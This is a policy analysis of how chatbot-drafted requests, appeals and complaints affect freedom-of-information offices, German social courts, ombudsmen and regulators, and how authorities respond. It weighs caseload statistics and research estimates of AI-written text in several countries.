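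The ICO also offers wording that authorities can put on their websites to ask people who use AI to check that they are requesting only the information they want, that the text is short and that the facts are right. Adding this costs almost nothing and should help with people who did not realise that their chatbot had drafted a request for too much information, but it will do little about anyone who wants to cause trouble.

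The ICO judges requests on their effects, which avoids the problem of recognising AI that the American survey exposed. This saves less time than a filter would, because someone still has to read a six-page letter to find the one question in it. But an authority that follows the guidance is unlikely to reject a genuine request just because it sounds like a chatbot.

### Australia's application fee

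In September 2025, Australia's government introduced the Freedom of Information Amendment Bill, which would have brought back the application fees that the country abolished in 2010. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025), the bill would also have banned anonymous requests, let agencies refuse any request likely to take more than 40 hours, and protected more Cabinet documents from release.

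The government never published how much the fee would be. Critics expected about A$50, in line with state and territory fees, which range from A$30 to A$57.65 everywhere except the Australian Capital Territory, which charges none. People asking for their own personal information would have paid nothing, and people in financial hardship could have applied for a waiver.

Ministers gave AI as one of the reasons. Rintoul's *Labor’s blame of ‘AI bots, foreign actors, criminal gangs’ for FOI attack* quotes the health minister, Mark Butler, as saying of anonymous requests, "Many of them we're sure are AI-bot generated". Information Age's *AI and trolls clogging broken FOI system, govt claims* reported that the communications minister, Anika Wells, said it was "very apparent" that many of the requests her office received were auto-generated.

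The main example was eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Records requests to the agency rose by 2,288% in 2023–24, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese cited the surge while warning that AI made it possible to "disrupt an agency completely". But Startup Daily's *Why Albanese government claims that AI is behind a surge in FOI* (2025) traced the requests to a web form set up by the Free Speech Union of Australia. People used the form to ask what eSafety held about their names or social media accounts. The union's co-founder described the form as "more or less 1990s technology" with no AI in it, and eSafety acknowledged in published documents that many real people had applied.

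The requests did strain eSafety. The regulator said many of them were part of a campaign to divert its resources, and that people had admitted this on social media. But the case is evidence of the effect of organised campaigns and web forms, not of AI. The number of requests was also small nationally. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland spoke of 600 over three months, while all agencies together received 34,706 in 2023–24. The proposed fee might not have applied to many of the 600, because the applicants were asking for information about themselves.

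When senators questioned officials, one from Home Affairs said the department's systems did not record how many requests came from AI or bots, and "we don't necessarily have evidence of that actually occurring". The chief operating officer of Rowland's own department told them he had "no knowledge" of hostile foreign groups or criminal gangs using the law. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Key issues* records that the department had received advice from the intelligence community about foreign actors, but describes the advice as classified, so outsiders could not assess it.

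There was better evidence that people were using chatbots to write requests. Services Australia, which runs the country's welfare payments, had told the information regulator that it had noticed requests written by AI. Celeste Moran of the Attorney-General's Department told the Senate committee that agencies found such requests long and hard to understand, and sometimes had to contact the applicant several times to find out what they wanted. British officers made much the same complaints. These complaints describe people who need help writing a clearer request, rather than bots overwhelming the system.

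Moran's foreign example was weaker. She said that AI tools had generated thousands of requests around the 2020 US presidential election, which had led Washington State to let agencies refuse requests from bots. But Washington had adopted that rule in 2017, and ChatGPT was not released until two years after the election. Her argument that the bill had "one eye on the future" was fairer, because a government can reasonably prepare for a problem before it becomes serious. Ministers, however, had told the public that the problem already existed.

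The fee would have raised very little. In 2024–25 agencies received 43,456 requests, about a quarter more than the year before, and 74% were for personal information. Charging A$50 for each of the rest would have raised about A$565,000, or 0.6% of the nearly A$100 million that agencies spent on requests. The fee's purpose was to deter people. It would probably have deterred automated flooding, because a thousand requests would have cost A$50,000. But a freelance journalist would also have paid A$1,000 for the 20 requests that one investigation might need. The Australian Lawyers Alliance pointed out that a hostile foreign government could easily afford A$50.

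Senator David Shoebridge of the Greens asked why departments had not tried a CAPTCHA first. Officials replied that people could also apply by post or email. Shoebridge doubted that bots would use the post, but a CAPTCHA would not stop requests sent by email. Closing that gap would have required changing the law, which does not make applicants use any particular form. Other critics thought agencies should reduce demand by publishing more records before anyone requested them.

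The government amended the bill so that a journalist, lawyer or friend could request non-personal information on a whistleblower's behalf without naming them. The opposition, the Greens and independent senators still refused to support it. On 5 March 2026 the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, withdrew the bill, telling the Senate that it would not pass in its current form and that the government would bring reforms back. In that speech, recorded in Senate Hansard (2026), she blamed the internet for letting anyone in the world send large numbers of requests without paying, and mentioned AI only to say that the 1982 law predated it.

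## Benefit and tax disputes

Germany's social courts hear disputes about pensions, health insurance, disability and income support. People can sue there over a refused benefit without paying court fees. The courts have received many more cases since 2025, and several courts partly blame chatbots for the increase.

A person who disagrees with a decision normally starts by filing an objection with the office that made it. If the office rejects the objection, the person can sue. Someone who can't wait for a judgment, perhaps because the rent is due, can also ask the court for an urgent order. At the court in Duisburg, ordinary claims took an average of 13.65 months in 2025, and urgent applications 1.65 months.

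### What a claim costs each side

Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026), the press pack of a court in the Ruhr area, explains why suing is cheap for benefit claimants. They pay no court fees and nothing for the expert reports the court needs. They don't have to hire a lawyer, and if they lose they don't have to pay the authority's costs. The court must also investigate the facts itself, so a claimant can start a case without gathering all the evidence first. The main remaining obstacle was the effort of writing to the court, which a chatbot now largely removes.

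Judges' work has not become lighter. *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), a report by the higher social court in the state of Hesse (Hessisches Landessozialgericht), explains that judges must read each submission in full and work through its factual and legal arguments. For an urgent order, the judge must decide whether the person is probably entitled to the benefit and whether the matter cannot wait.

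Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) reports that applications now often run to 20 pages or more. In Saxony, some claims have reached 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). At two minutes a page, a judge needs 40 minutes to read 20 pages and ten hours to read 300, before checking any of the law.

Checking an AI-written submission can take longer than reading it. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) describes convincing arguments that rest on invented law or nonexistent rulings. In Hesse, judges who ask a question may get another long AI-written submission that answers it incompletely and contains new false references. The Hesse court also complains that people trust the chatbot's legal assessment more than the court's explanations.

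### The 55% rise

Schmitz and colleagues write that some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI. The figure is real but covers only urgent applications in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, as Neue Richter*innenvereinigung's *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a statement by an association of judges, makes clear. Ordinary claims there rose far less, and the same happened elsewhere:

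| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Ordinary claims | Urgent applications |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (survey by a judges' journal) | +10% | +47% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | +9% | +55% |
| Duisburg | +10% | +53% |
| Gelsenkirchen | +13% | +42% |

Urgent applications are a small part of the total caseload. North Rhine-Westphalia's social courts received 4,888 in 2024, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Anträge auf einstweiligen Rechtsschutz vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). A 55% rise would bring that to about 7,600. Ordinary claims rose from 60,671 to 66,308, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). On these figures, the combined caseload grew by about 13%.

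The comparison with 2024 also makes the rise look more unusual than it was. The same courts received 8,569 urgent applications in 2016, and they received more ordinary claims in every year from 2014 to 2021 than in 2025. Those larger caseloads came before chatbots were widely used, though the submissions may have been shorter and the courts may have had more judges.

More recent figures make the increase harder to explain as a return to normal. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) gives national figures for disputes with job centres, the offices that pay basic income support to people who are out of work or earn too little. From January to July 2026, objections were up 31% on the same months of 2025, lawsuits 19% and urgent applications 125%. Urgent applications rose in all 16 states and more than doubled in 12. Hesse's social courts received 6,138 cases of all kinds in the first quarter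 of 2026, up 46% on a year earlier. At that rate, 2026 would be their busiest year since 2019.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

No court has counted AI-written claims. Judges in Gelsenkirchen rely on experience, because people rarely say they used a chatbot. They believe that AI helped write a substantial share of submissions about basic income support, especially from people without lawyers, but that it still plays a minor part in pension cases. The Duisburg court makes the strongest claim, saying there are many signs that AI was largely responsible for the jump in urgent applications in the second half of 2025. The judges' association blames AI only "in part".

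The Hesse court attributes the increase in cases to a weak economy and the rising cost of living. It discusses AI mainly as a reason why each case takes more work, whereas Duisburg describes AI as increasing both the number of cases and the work each one takes.

Duisburg's figures partly support its view. Ordinary claims about basic income support rose by only 1%, from 2,530 to 2,555, while urgent applications about it rose by 45%, from 503 to 728. Greater poverty or stricter job centres alone would probably have increased both. Chatbots that readily suggest urgent applications could explain the difference. Gelsenkirchen's judges have noticed people applying for urgent orders or access to files as a precaution, even when their case doesn't require it. But people can seek an urgent order while the job centre is still considering their objection, so some of these disputes may not have reached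 the court as ordinary claims until 2026.

Other figures from Duisburg point to local causes. About 150 of the court's 375 additional urgent applications did not concern basic income support. The court reports many disputes, most of them urgent, over assistants for children in daycare after a regional authority changed its rules for approving these assistants. Pension cases, in which judges in neighbouring Gelsenkirchen see little AI, rose by 14%, compared with 8% for income support cases.

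Hardship is the main rival explanation nationally. The study Sell discusses suggests growing financial pressure on people with low incomes may explain the rise in urgent applications, and a campaigner he quotes says job centres have become much harsher. The groups making these claims see the people affected every day, but they also want more money for advice centres. The timing does not fit the hardship explanation well, because German prices rose fastest in 2022 and 2023, when urgent applications in North Rhine-Westphalia stayed around 5,000 a year.

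The timing is also a problem for the AI explanation, because cases in Hesse kept falling slightly for two years after ChatGPT appeared and began to climb only in the second quarter of 2025. Perhaps people needed time to discover that they could use a chatbot to write to a court. New income support rules, with stricter penalties and checks on assets, took effect on 1 July 2026. They can hardly explain a rise that began more than a year earlier, but they will make AI's effect harder to measure from now on.

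AI probably caused a substantial part of the growth in urgent applications and a smaller part of the growth in ordinary claims. The courts could estimate AI's share more precisely without trying to detect AI text. Hesse has kept all new case files electronically since June 2023, so its courts could compare the length of submissions from people with and without lawyers, quarter by quarter. If AI is the main cause, the number and length of submissions should have grown mostly among people without lawyers.

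Staffing matters here, as it did for American records requests. Duisburg received 13% more cases in 2025, but its number of full-time-equivalent judges fell from 31.3 to 29.4, so new cases per full-time judge rose by 21%. Some courts have coped with the increase in cases. *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025* reports that the Detmold court received 11% more cases but ended the year with a slightly smaller backlog.

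### How often claimants succeed

If chatbots mostly produce hopeless claims, success rates should fall. The published rates vary widely, largely because courts count different things:

| Court and year | Cases counted | At least partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse, 2025 | Ordinary claims decided by a judge | 16% |
| Hesse, 2025 | Urgent applications decided by a judge | 16% |
| Saxony, 2025 | Ordinary claims decided by a judge | 21% |
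| North Rhine-Westphalia, 2025 | All completed ordinary claims | 33% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, 2025 | Completed claims about basic income support | 20% |

Hesse's 16% looks low partly because judges there decided only 22% of completed claims. The rest ended in other ways, such as a settlement, a withdrawal or a concession by the authority. When an authority concedes because it sees that it will lose, the claimant has won, but that case is not counted in the 16%. Medienservice Sachsen reports 1,403 concessions and 576 settlements, but also 5,643 withdrawals. A withdrawal can mean that the claimant gave up or that the judge explained why the case was hopeless.

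Saxony's success rate in decided claims fell from 26% in 2022 to 23% in 2024 and 21% in 2025. The decline is consistent with weaker claims, but it began before the surge. Ordinary claims also take more than a year on average, so many of those decided in 2025 were filed in 2024 or earlier, and the 2025 rate is weak evidence about claims written with chatbots late that year. Urgent applications would be a much better test because courts decide them within weeks.

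More people could get what they are legally owed even if the success rate falls. If 100 people apply and 25% succeed, the court helps 25. If 155 apply and 20% succeed, it helps 31, but the judge also has to read 49 more failed applications.

The authorities' own mistakes cause much of this work. Sell reports about half a million objections to job centre decisions in 2025. Between a quarter and a third of completed objections led to at least a partial correction, and 51% of the successful ones succeeded because of an error or omission by the office. Better first decisions would prevent some objections without making it harder to complain.

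### Chatbots in place of lawyers

Many claimants turn to a chatbot because they can't find a lawyer. Germany has about 1,600 specialist lawyers in social law and more than 11,300 in employment law, according to figures that members of parliament cite in *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government's answer to their questions. The state's legal advice scheme pays poorly. A lawyer earns €42 for advising a client and €102 for handling an objection, even if the file runs to hundreds of pages.

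A good lawyer saves the court time by cutting the story down to the facts that matter and by telling clients when they are likely to lose. A chatbot often does neither unless asked. The judges' association and the Duisburg court both acknowledge that chatbots still have clear advantages for people who write poor German or have no other help.

Bad chatbot advice can cost a claimant money. The judges' association describes chatbots that recommend an urgent application to the court before the person has applied to the job centre. Suppose a woman loses her job in March and follows that advice. The court can't order the job centre to pay a benefit she hasn't claimed, and basic income support generally doesn't cover months before the month of application. If she doesn't learn of the mistake until May, she may have lost two months' support. Chatbots also often fail to mention that unemployment benefit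 requires formal registration as unemployed.

Such mistakes make other claimants wait longer. Courts deal with urgent applications first, so a judge who spends time on an unnecessary one has less time for other people's disability or pension cases. The delay seems modest so far. Ordinary claims in Duisburg took less time in 2025 than in 2024, while those in Hesse took slightly longer, at 20.7 months instead of 20.

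### The courts' response

In this dispute the claimants automated first. The Hesse court now wants judges to have AI that would reduce long submissions to their essential facts and check references to earlier rulings. It cites claimants' use of AI as a reason, which makes this one of the clearer examples of an arms race. The federal government's answer lists several AI projects in German courts, including MAKI in Lower Saxony, which is meant to help judges analyse files and submissions in mass litigation. Most of the projects concern routine work such as removing names from judgments, and the government insists that a human judge must make every final decision.

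Checking references is the safer of Hesse's two ideas. Software can look up whether a ruling exists, and a judge can confirm the result in seconds. Summarising is riskier because a 300-page claim written by a chatbot may mention an important fact only once, such as that the claimant handed in a missing bank statement before the deadline. If the summary leaves that out, the judge may never ask about it, despite the court's duty to investigate, and the claimant would then lose money through the court's error.

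The Hesse court also suggests rethinking free access, arguing that people now pursue hopeless and sometimes absurd claims because they risk nothing. Saxony's justice minister is also considering a fee. The Hesse court points out that authorities are bound by law and already review their decisions when people object. But objections uncover many errors, which weakens that argument considerably.

### British appeals since 2022

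A similar claim about Britain is that AI tools have pushed benefit appeals up by more than 60% since 2022. As in North Rhine-Westphalia, much of the increase comes from the choice of starting year. Appeals fell sharply during the pandemic, when benefit offices made fewer of the decisions that people usually dispute, and were still below their earlier level in 2022.

Claims for the main disability benefit, the personal independence payment, also rose steeply after the pandemic. If an office decides twice as many claims and people dispute the same share of them, appeals will double even if nobody uses AI. A better test would be the number of appeals per 100 appealable decisions. That rate could also rise because decisions became harsher, so researchers would also need to check the share of appeals that succeed. AI may well have contributed, but the increase in appeals alone is poor evidence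 of it.

### Brazilian medical certificates

Brazil's sickness benefit is vulnerable to false evidence. The social insurance agency, INSS, lets many workers claim by uploading a doctor's certificate, where they once had to attend a medical examination. This spares sick people a journey and a long wait, but INSS has to rely on the certificate instead of its own examination. AI has made convincing forgeries easier to produce, and INSS now uses AI to look for them. Schmitz and colleagues class the case as qualitative flooding.

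Even a fairly accurate detector can wrongly flag many honest people. Suppose workers upload 100,000 certificates, of which 2,000 are forged. A detector that catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of genuine certificates would flag 1,800 forgeries and 1,960 genuine certificates, so more than half of those flagged would be genuine. If INSS refused every flagged claim, the honest workers would lose their income while ill and have to prove that their doctor's notes were real.

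Inviting only the flagged workers to an examination would avoid most of this harm. The agency would hold 3,760 examinations instead of 100,000, so it would keep nearly all of the saving. In this case, the fraud with AI came after the government replaced the examination with an upload, which created the opening for it.

### Dutch property valuations

Dutch municipalities value every home each year to set local taxes, generally using statistical models. Owners can object for free. For years, firms have offered to object on their behalf at no charge, and have made their money from the compensation for legal costs that a municipality pays when an objection succeeds. An owner might save only a few euros in tax while the firm earned several hundred. Schmitz and colleagues count these objections as both quantitative and qualitative flooding.

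Since 2024, Dutch law has cut the standard compensation to a quarter and required municipalities to pay it to the owner, leaving the firm to collect its share. The change targets the firm's financial incentive without limiting the owner's right to object. But AI could undo part of the effect. For example, a firm that wins 30% of its objections and received €600 for each success would have averaged €180 per objection before the change and would average €45 now. It would lose money if each objection cost €60 to prepare, but make a profit if AI cut that cost to €10.

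Here too, municipalities automated first. They value homes with models, and nobody checks the valuations house by house. If a model overvalues a home, the owner pays too much tax unless somebody objects. Taxpayers as a whole pay for weak objections, because municipal staff have to answer them even if the municipality pays no compensation.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Some governments have begun using AI to help answer appeals without waiting for AI-written appeals to arrive. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that Nevada's employment department, which had built up a large backlog during the pandemic, had agreed to pay Google more than $1 million for a system to help decide unemployment appeals. A human referee holds the hearing. The system then analyses the transcript and evidence and drafts a decision, which the referee reviews before the department issues it. The system was meant to produce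 in minutes a draft that could take a referee hours to write.

The department promised that no decision would go out without human review. The protection this gives depends on how long the review takes. A referee who heard the witnesses may spot an invented fact at once, but one who has to clear dozens of drafts a day, some from hearings held weeks earlier, may only check that the text reads well. Pressure to clear the backlog makes this superficial kind of review more likely.

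Factual errors are particularly dangerous at this stage because American courts generally accept an agency's findings of fact if the record contains enough evidence for them, and focus on whether the agency applied the law correctly. If a referee signs a draft with the mistaken finding that a worker quit, a judge may not reopen the question. The worker would lose weeks of benefit and might have to repay money already received. The department could measure the risk by having referees write some decisions without seeing a draft, then comparing the results.

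### Medicare approvals and patients' appeals

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a pilot called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help check whether certain treatments are medically necessary. These treatments include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and a type of knee surgery. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have their claim reviewed before Medicare pays. The rules require a qualified clinician to make any decision to refuse.

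Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. That gives them a financial reason to refuse requests, and a patient who is wrongly refused goes without treatment. Patients and doctors can resubmit a request or appeal, so the share of refusals that are reversed will be one of the more useful measures of the pilot.

Figures from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance alternative to traditional Medicare, show the value and limits of that measure. KFF, a health research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed fewer than 12% of refused approval requests in 2023, and that insurers at least partly reversed more than 80% of the refusals that were appealed. That is about 12 appeals and 10 reversals for every 100 refusals. People probably appeal the clearest mistakes, so the other 88 refusals were probably wrong less often.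 But if even a quarter of them were wrong, 22 patients accepted a mistaken refusal, about twice as many as won an appeal. These figures combine human and automated decisions and do not measure how often the WISeR companies err.

Patients can now use tools such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health to draft an appeal from the refusal letter and their medical details. These tools were made mainly for disputes with private insurers, which had already been automating their reviews for years. Few people appeal, so a large increase in appeals would probably correct many wrong refusals before it produced many pointless appeals. Insurers and Medicare's contractors would also have more letters to answer and a stronger reason to use software to read them.

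## Complaints to ombudsmen and regulators

An ombudsman usually considers a complaint only after the person has taken it to the body concerned and is unhappy with the answer. The service is normally free, but people have to know that ombudsmen exist, choose the right one and complain at the right stage.

A chatbot can tell people where to complain, and it can write the complaint for them. Advice on where to complain mostly increases the number of complaints, because it brings in people who had never heard of the office. Drafting mostly makes complaints longer, though it also brings in people who would have given up on writing one themselves. An office that wants to reduce its workload needs to know which of these is happening, because a clearer web page may redirect people who have come to the wrong place but won't make complaints shorter.

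### Chatbots that recommend an ombudsman

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions such as the European Commission. It handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 the year before. Its *Annual Report 2025* attributes the rise partly to people learning from AI tools that the office exists. The office welcomes the publicity but says the extra work has put a significant strain on its resources.

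Few of the additional complaints led to inquiries. The European Ombudsman opened 492 inquiries in 2025, up from 415. That is one additional inquiry for every 16 additional complaints, compared with one inquiry for every five or six complaints in 2024. Inadmissible complaints rose by 86%, often because the person had not first contacted the institution concerned. In earlier years staff would have told the person to do that, but now they often find that the institution named in the complaint isn't responsible for the problem.

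Complaints outside the office's mandate rose by 62%, from 1,389 to 2,249. The office says this appears to be partly because people use AI to formulate complaints, and it also suspects that some people complain on a chatbot's advice. But it also received several mass complaints about political events, including the war in the Middle East and the annulment of Romania's 2024 presidential election, and it doesn't say how many of the 2,249 these account for. Nor does it say how many people came on a chatbot's advice. Asking on the complaint form how people heard of the office would be an easy way to count them.

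In October 2025 the office stopped registering complaints that arrive by email. Senders now get a standard message that explains the mandate and links to an online form. From January to October, about 67% of complaints fell outside the mandate. The share dropped to 47% over the last two months of the year, and the office calls the change decisive. Part of the drop must come from the new way of counting, since misdirected emails no longer enter the statistics. The office redirected 459 emails in 2025. If it published how many of those senders completed the form, and how many of their complaints were valid, outsiders could tell whether the change mainly deterred hopeless complaints or also deterred valid ones.

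The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has an even clearer problem with misdirected complaints. It received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024. Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* calls this a rise of almost 500%, but the total grew to nearly five times the 2024 figure, a rise of 391%. The supervisor linked the surge to AI-based tools. These complaints concerned companies, national authorities and international organisations, which mostly fall under other regulators, and the office rejected most of them as inadmissible. A chatbot asked where to send a data protection complaint in Europe could easily suggest this office because of its name.

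Chatbots can also convince people that they have a grievance when they don't. Belgium's Pensions Ombudsman has received complaints from people whose chatbot contradicted the pension service, which was almost always right, according to European Pensions' *‘New development’ as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints*. The chatbot was usually wrong when the person had not specified the pension scheme or had not said that the pension was Belgian rather than Dutch or French. The ombudsman found 31% of complaints well founded in 2025, the lowest share since the office began. Bad AI advice may have contributed, but the ombudsman sees the figure mainly as a sign that the pension services are performing well.

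### Rising caseloads and their other causes

Many other offices have reported large increases, but few of them clearly blame AI.

| Office | Reported growth | Evidence about AI | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | +54%, 2024 to 2025 | Office names it as a partial cause | Mass complaints, greater awareness |
| Property Ombudsman (UK) | Over 50%, first half of 2024 to first half of 2026 | Named as one of several causes | New tenancy law, greater awareness |
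| Australian Financial Complaints Authority | +23%, first quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | Office reports more AI use | Misconduct in finance |
| Housing Ombudsman (England) | +42% in decisions, 2022–23 to 2024–25 | Ombudsman has heard that residents may use it | Poor housing, more decisions by the office |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (US) | About fivefold since 2022 | Researchers have estimated the AI-written share | Bulk disputes over credit reports |

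The Property Ombudsman handles complaints about estate and letting agents. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, lists AI, the Renters' Rights Act and consumers' greater awareness of their rights as causes of the rise in complaints. Nobody has estimated how much each contributed, and a major change in tenancy law would probably have increased complaints even without AI.

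The Australian authority's statement is weaker evidence than headlines about it suggest. The authority told Capital Brief, for *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*, that it had received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026. A spokesperson said that consumers were using AI more, and that irrelevant material and legal arguments that don't apply in Australia can slow the work down, but did not say that AI had caused the 23% rise.

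The figures for England's Housing Ombudsman, which handles disputes between social housing tenants and their landlords, need even more care. The largest reported rise in complaints, from about 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, seems to use a count of decisions for the second figure. Housing Today's *Housing Ombudsman case determinations up 30% on last year* reports that the office issued 7,008 determinations in 2024–25, up from 5,465, after setting a target of 1,400 more. An office that works through its cases faster will issue more decisions even if no more people complain. Overall volumes, which include enquiries, rose by 9% in 2024–25.

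The ombudsman, Richard Blakeway, has been cautious about AI. In *Will complaint-handling be one of the first social landlord services exposed*, he describes a sharp increase in referrals in August 2025 and "hearing residents may be using AI to escalate complaints". He has said much more about the state of the housing. According to the BBC's *Social housing complaints soar as watchdog warns of 'simmering anger'*, complaints about substandard living conditions, such as leaks, damp and mould, grew more than fivefold over five years, a period that began before ChatGPT existed.

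The best British overview is the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025), a briefing on six public service ombudsmen. From 2022–23 to 2024–25, their caseloads grew by between 16% in Wales and 42% at the Housing Ombudsman, though each office counts cases differently. The briefing attributes rising demand to strained public services, greater public awareness and complainants' use of AI, but describes the causes as still "insufficiently understood". The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman is commissioning research into them.

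Four of the six offices upheld between 71% and 86% of cases in 2024–25, and Scotland's rate had risen by 20% over three years. This is some evidence that chatbots aren't mostly producing groundless complaints, since those should lower the share upheld. But the rates generally cover cases that staff have already picked out as worth investigating, so they would hardly change if staff turned away many weak complaints at an early stage. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman received more than 123,000 enquiries that year and accepted 9,692 complaints for consideration.

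More recent figures from the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which covers English councils, suggest that services are failing. Its *What are people complaining about?* reports that complaints are up 65% for benefits and tax, 46% for housing and 41% for children's services. The ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, blames service failures and a deepening crisis of public confidence. The uneven growth fits that view fairly well. A chatbot can draft a complaint about a school place as easily as one about a tax bill, so chatbots alone would probably have raised complaints more evenly. But people may also turn to chatbots more readily when the rules are complicated, as they are for benefits.

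Monthly data could help separate these causes. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum used records requests to obtain three years of monthly data from a dozen British complaints bodies. He found a broad upward trend, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role. He thinks it would be surprising if AI played no part, because popular chatbots explain where to complain and then offer a draft. It is reasonable to infer from this that AI has increased complaints, but it doesn't show by how much.

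### Longer replies at the Financial Ombudsman

The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, told the financial regulator that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. An initial assessment is an investigator's first view of who is right. Either side can reject it and ask an ombudsman for a final decision.

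The service based the estimate on what it calls "early small sample analysis" and did not say how many cases it examined or how staff recognised AI. The estimate also covers only one stage of the process. AI's share of initial complaints could well be lower, because people who have just learned that they are likely to lose have more reason to ask a chatbot for counterarguments.

The service reported that some of these replies seemed to contain more coherent and better-structured arguments because of AI. Others were too long or incoherent, or cited laws and earlier ombudsman decisions that don't exist, which caseworkers then had to check. In some types of case, heavy AI use also coincided with more entrenched positions and affected how many cases went on to a final decision. This may burden the service more than reading the replies does, because it tries to settle most disputes quickly and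 informally at the first stage.

The worst examples came from claims firms and lawyers who represent consumers and may take up to 30% of any compensation. They have answered provisional decisions of six to eight pages with submissions of about 200 pages containing multiple errors. At two minutes a page, reading one of these takes almost seven hours. The service can report these representatives to their regulators, which gives it more power over them than over a confused customer.

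### The AI-written share of American complaints

The best measurements of AI-written complaints come from the United States, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes people's complaints to banks, lenders and credit agencies, and publishes the text if the consumer agrees. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 687,241 of these complaints, dating from January 2022 onwards. It estimated that language models had written or substantially modified about 18% of the text by August 2024.

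Their method estimates how much of a large batch of complaints is AI-written by comparing its vocabulary with two reference sets, one written by people before ChatGPT and one produced by a language model. For example, if "additionally" appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences, a rate of 3.6% in a new batch would fit a mixture of 80% human and 20% AI text. The researchers find the mixture that best fits many words at once. They don't try to decide who wrote any particular complaint, which is what AI-text detectors do, often unreliably.

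They tested the method on batches with a known share of AI text. It overestimated slightly every time:

| True AI share | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 12.2% |
| 15% | 17.1% |
| 25% | 26.5% |

Liang and colleagues' last estimate, 17.7%, therefore corresponds to a true share of about 16%. But the method misses AI text that people have edited heavily or that a newer model has made to sound more human, so they suggest treating their results as a lower bound. The share rose quickly from almost nothing to 15.3% by August 2023, then grew slowly over the following year. Either most of the people inclined to use a chatbot were already doing so, or the text was getting harder to recognise.

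At an estimated 18% of the total, AI-drafted complaints are too few to explain the fivefold growth in the bureau's complaints since 2022. For AI alone to turn every 100 complaints into 500, it would have had to produce 400 of the 500, or 80%. Even if none of the people who used a chatbot would have complained without one, AI drafting would have raised the total by only about 22%.

Other causes probably explain most of the growth in complaints up to 2024. Most of the bureau's complaints concern credit reports, and firms that promise to repair people's credit have long used templates to dispute entries in bulk. AI use may have grown a lot since August 2024, though, and the estimate can't detect people who asked a chatbot where to complain and then wrote the complaint themselves.

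### Do AI-assisted complaints succeed more often?

The same complaints provide the best evidence on results. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran a detector on complaints made after ChatGPT's release and counted a complaint as AI-assisted only if it scored at least 99%. Companies gave relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, in 49.3% of the AI-assisted cases and 39.9% of those that looked human-written.

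That gap could mislead, because people who use chatbots may be more determined, for example, or have stronger cases. Shin and colleagues therefore used two facts about each complainant's neighbourhood that help to predict AI use: how many households have internet access, and how many residents speak a language other than English at home. They also adjusted for the subject and content of the complaint and for local income and education. By this estimate, using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

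The method works only if the two neighbourhood facts affect relief solely through AI use. The researchers checked this on complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot, and found that neither fact predicted relief. This supports the assumption, but it can't rule out some other connection that arose later.

Their experiments are simpler and support the same conclusion. They had ChatGPT edit real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Across three experiments, 1,010 participants rated how likely they would be to offer compensation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Edited complaints scored about 0.3 points higher than the originals in the first two experiments. In the third, where both versions were equally long, the difference was 0.17. The effects are small and the decisions were hypothetical, but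 most participants had worked in finance.

So part of the benefit comes from presentation alone. This helps people with valid claims who write badly, but it could disadvantage anyone who complains without a chatbot. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators build writing help into their complaint forms and check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts the same way.

The result may not apply to ombudsmen. In the American system the company decides whether to offer relief, and it may do so more readily for someone who sounds prepared to escalate the complaint. An ombudsman examines evidence from both sides and should be less swayed by good prose. The data also end in March 2024, when the detector flagged only 9.8% of complaints. If nearly every complaint becomes well written, good writing will no longer make one stand out.

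### Who gains

Shin and colleagues found that, other things being equal, the people who used AI would have been less likely than others to win relief without it. At first, AI use also grew fastest in areas where many residents speak another language at home. Their detector flagged very few complaints written before ChatGPT, so false positives are unlikely to explain this pattern, even though AI-text detectors can mistake non-native speakers' writing for AI text.

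Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern for education. The AI-written share was 19.9% in areas where the proportion of residents with a degree was below the state median, and 17.4% elsewhere. The difference is small, and data about areas can't show that the less educated residents were the ones using AI. Rural people seem to use AI less, since the share was 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% in other areas.

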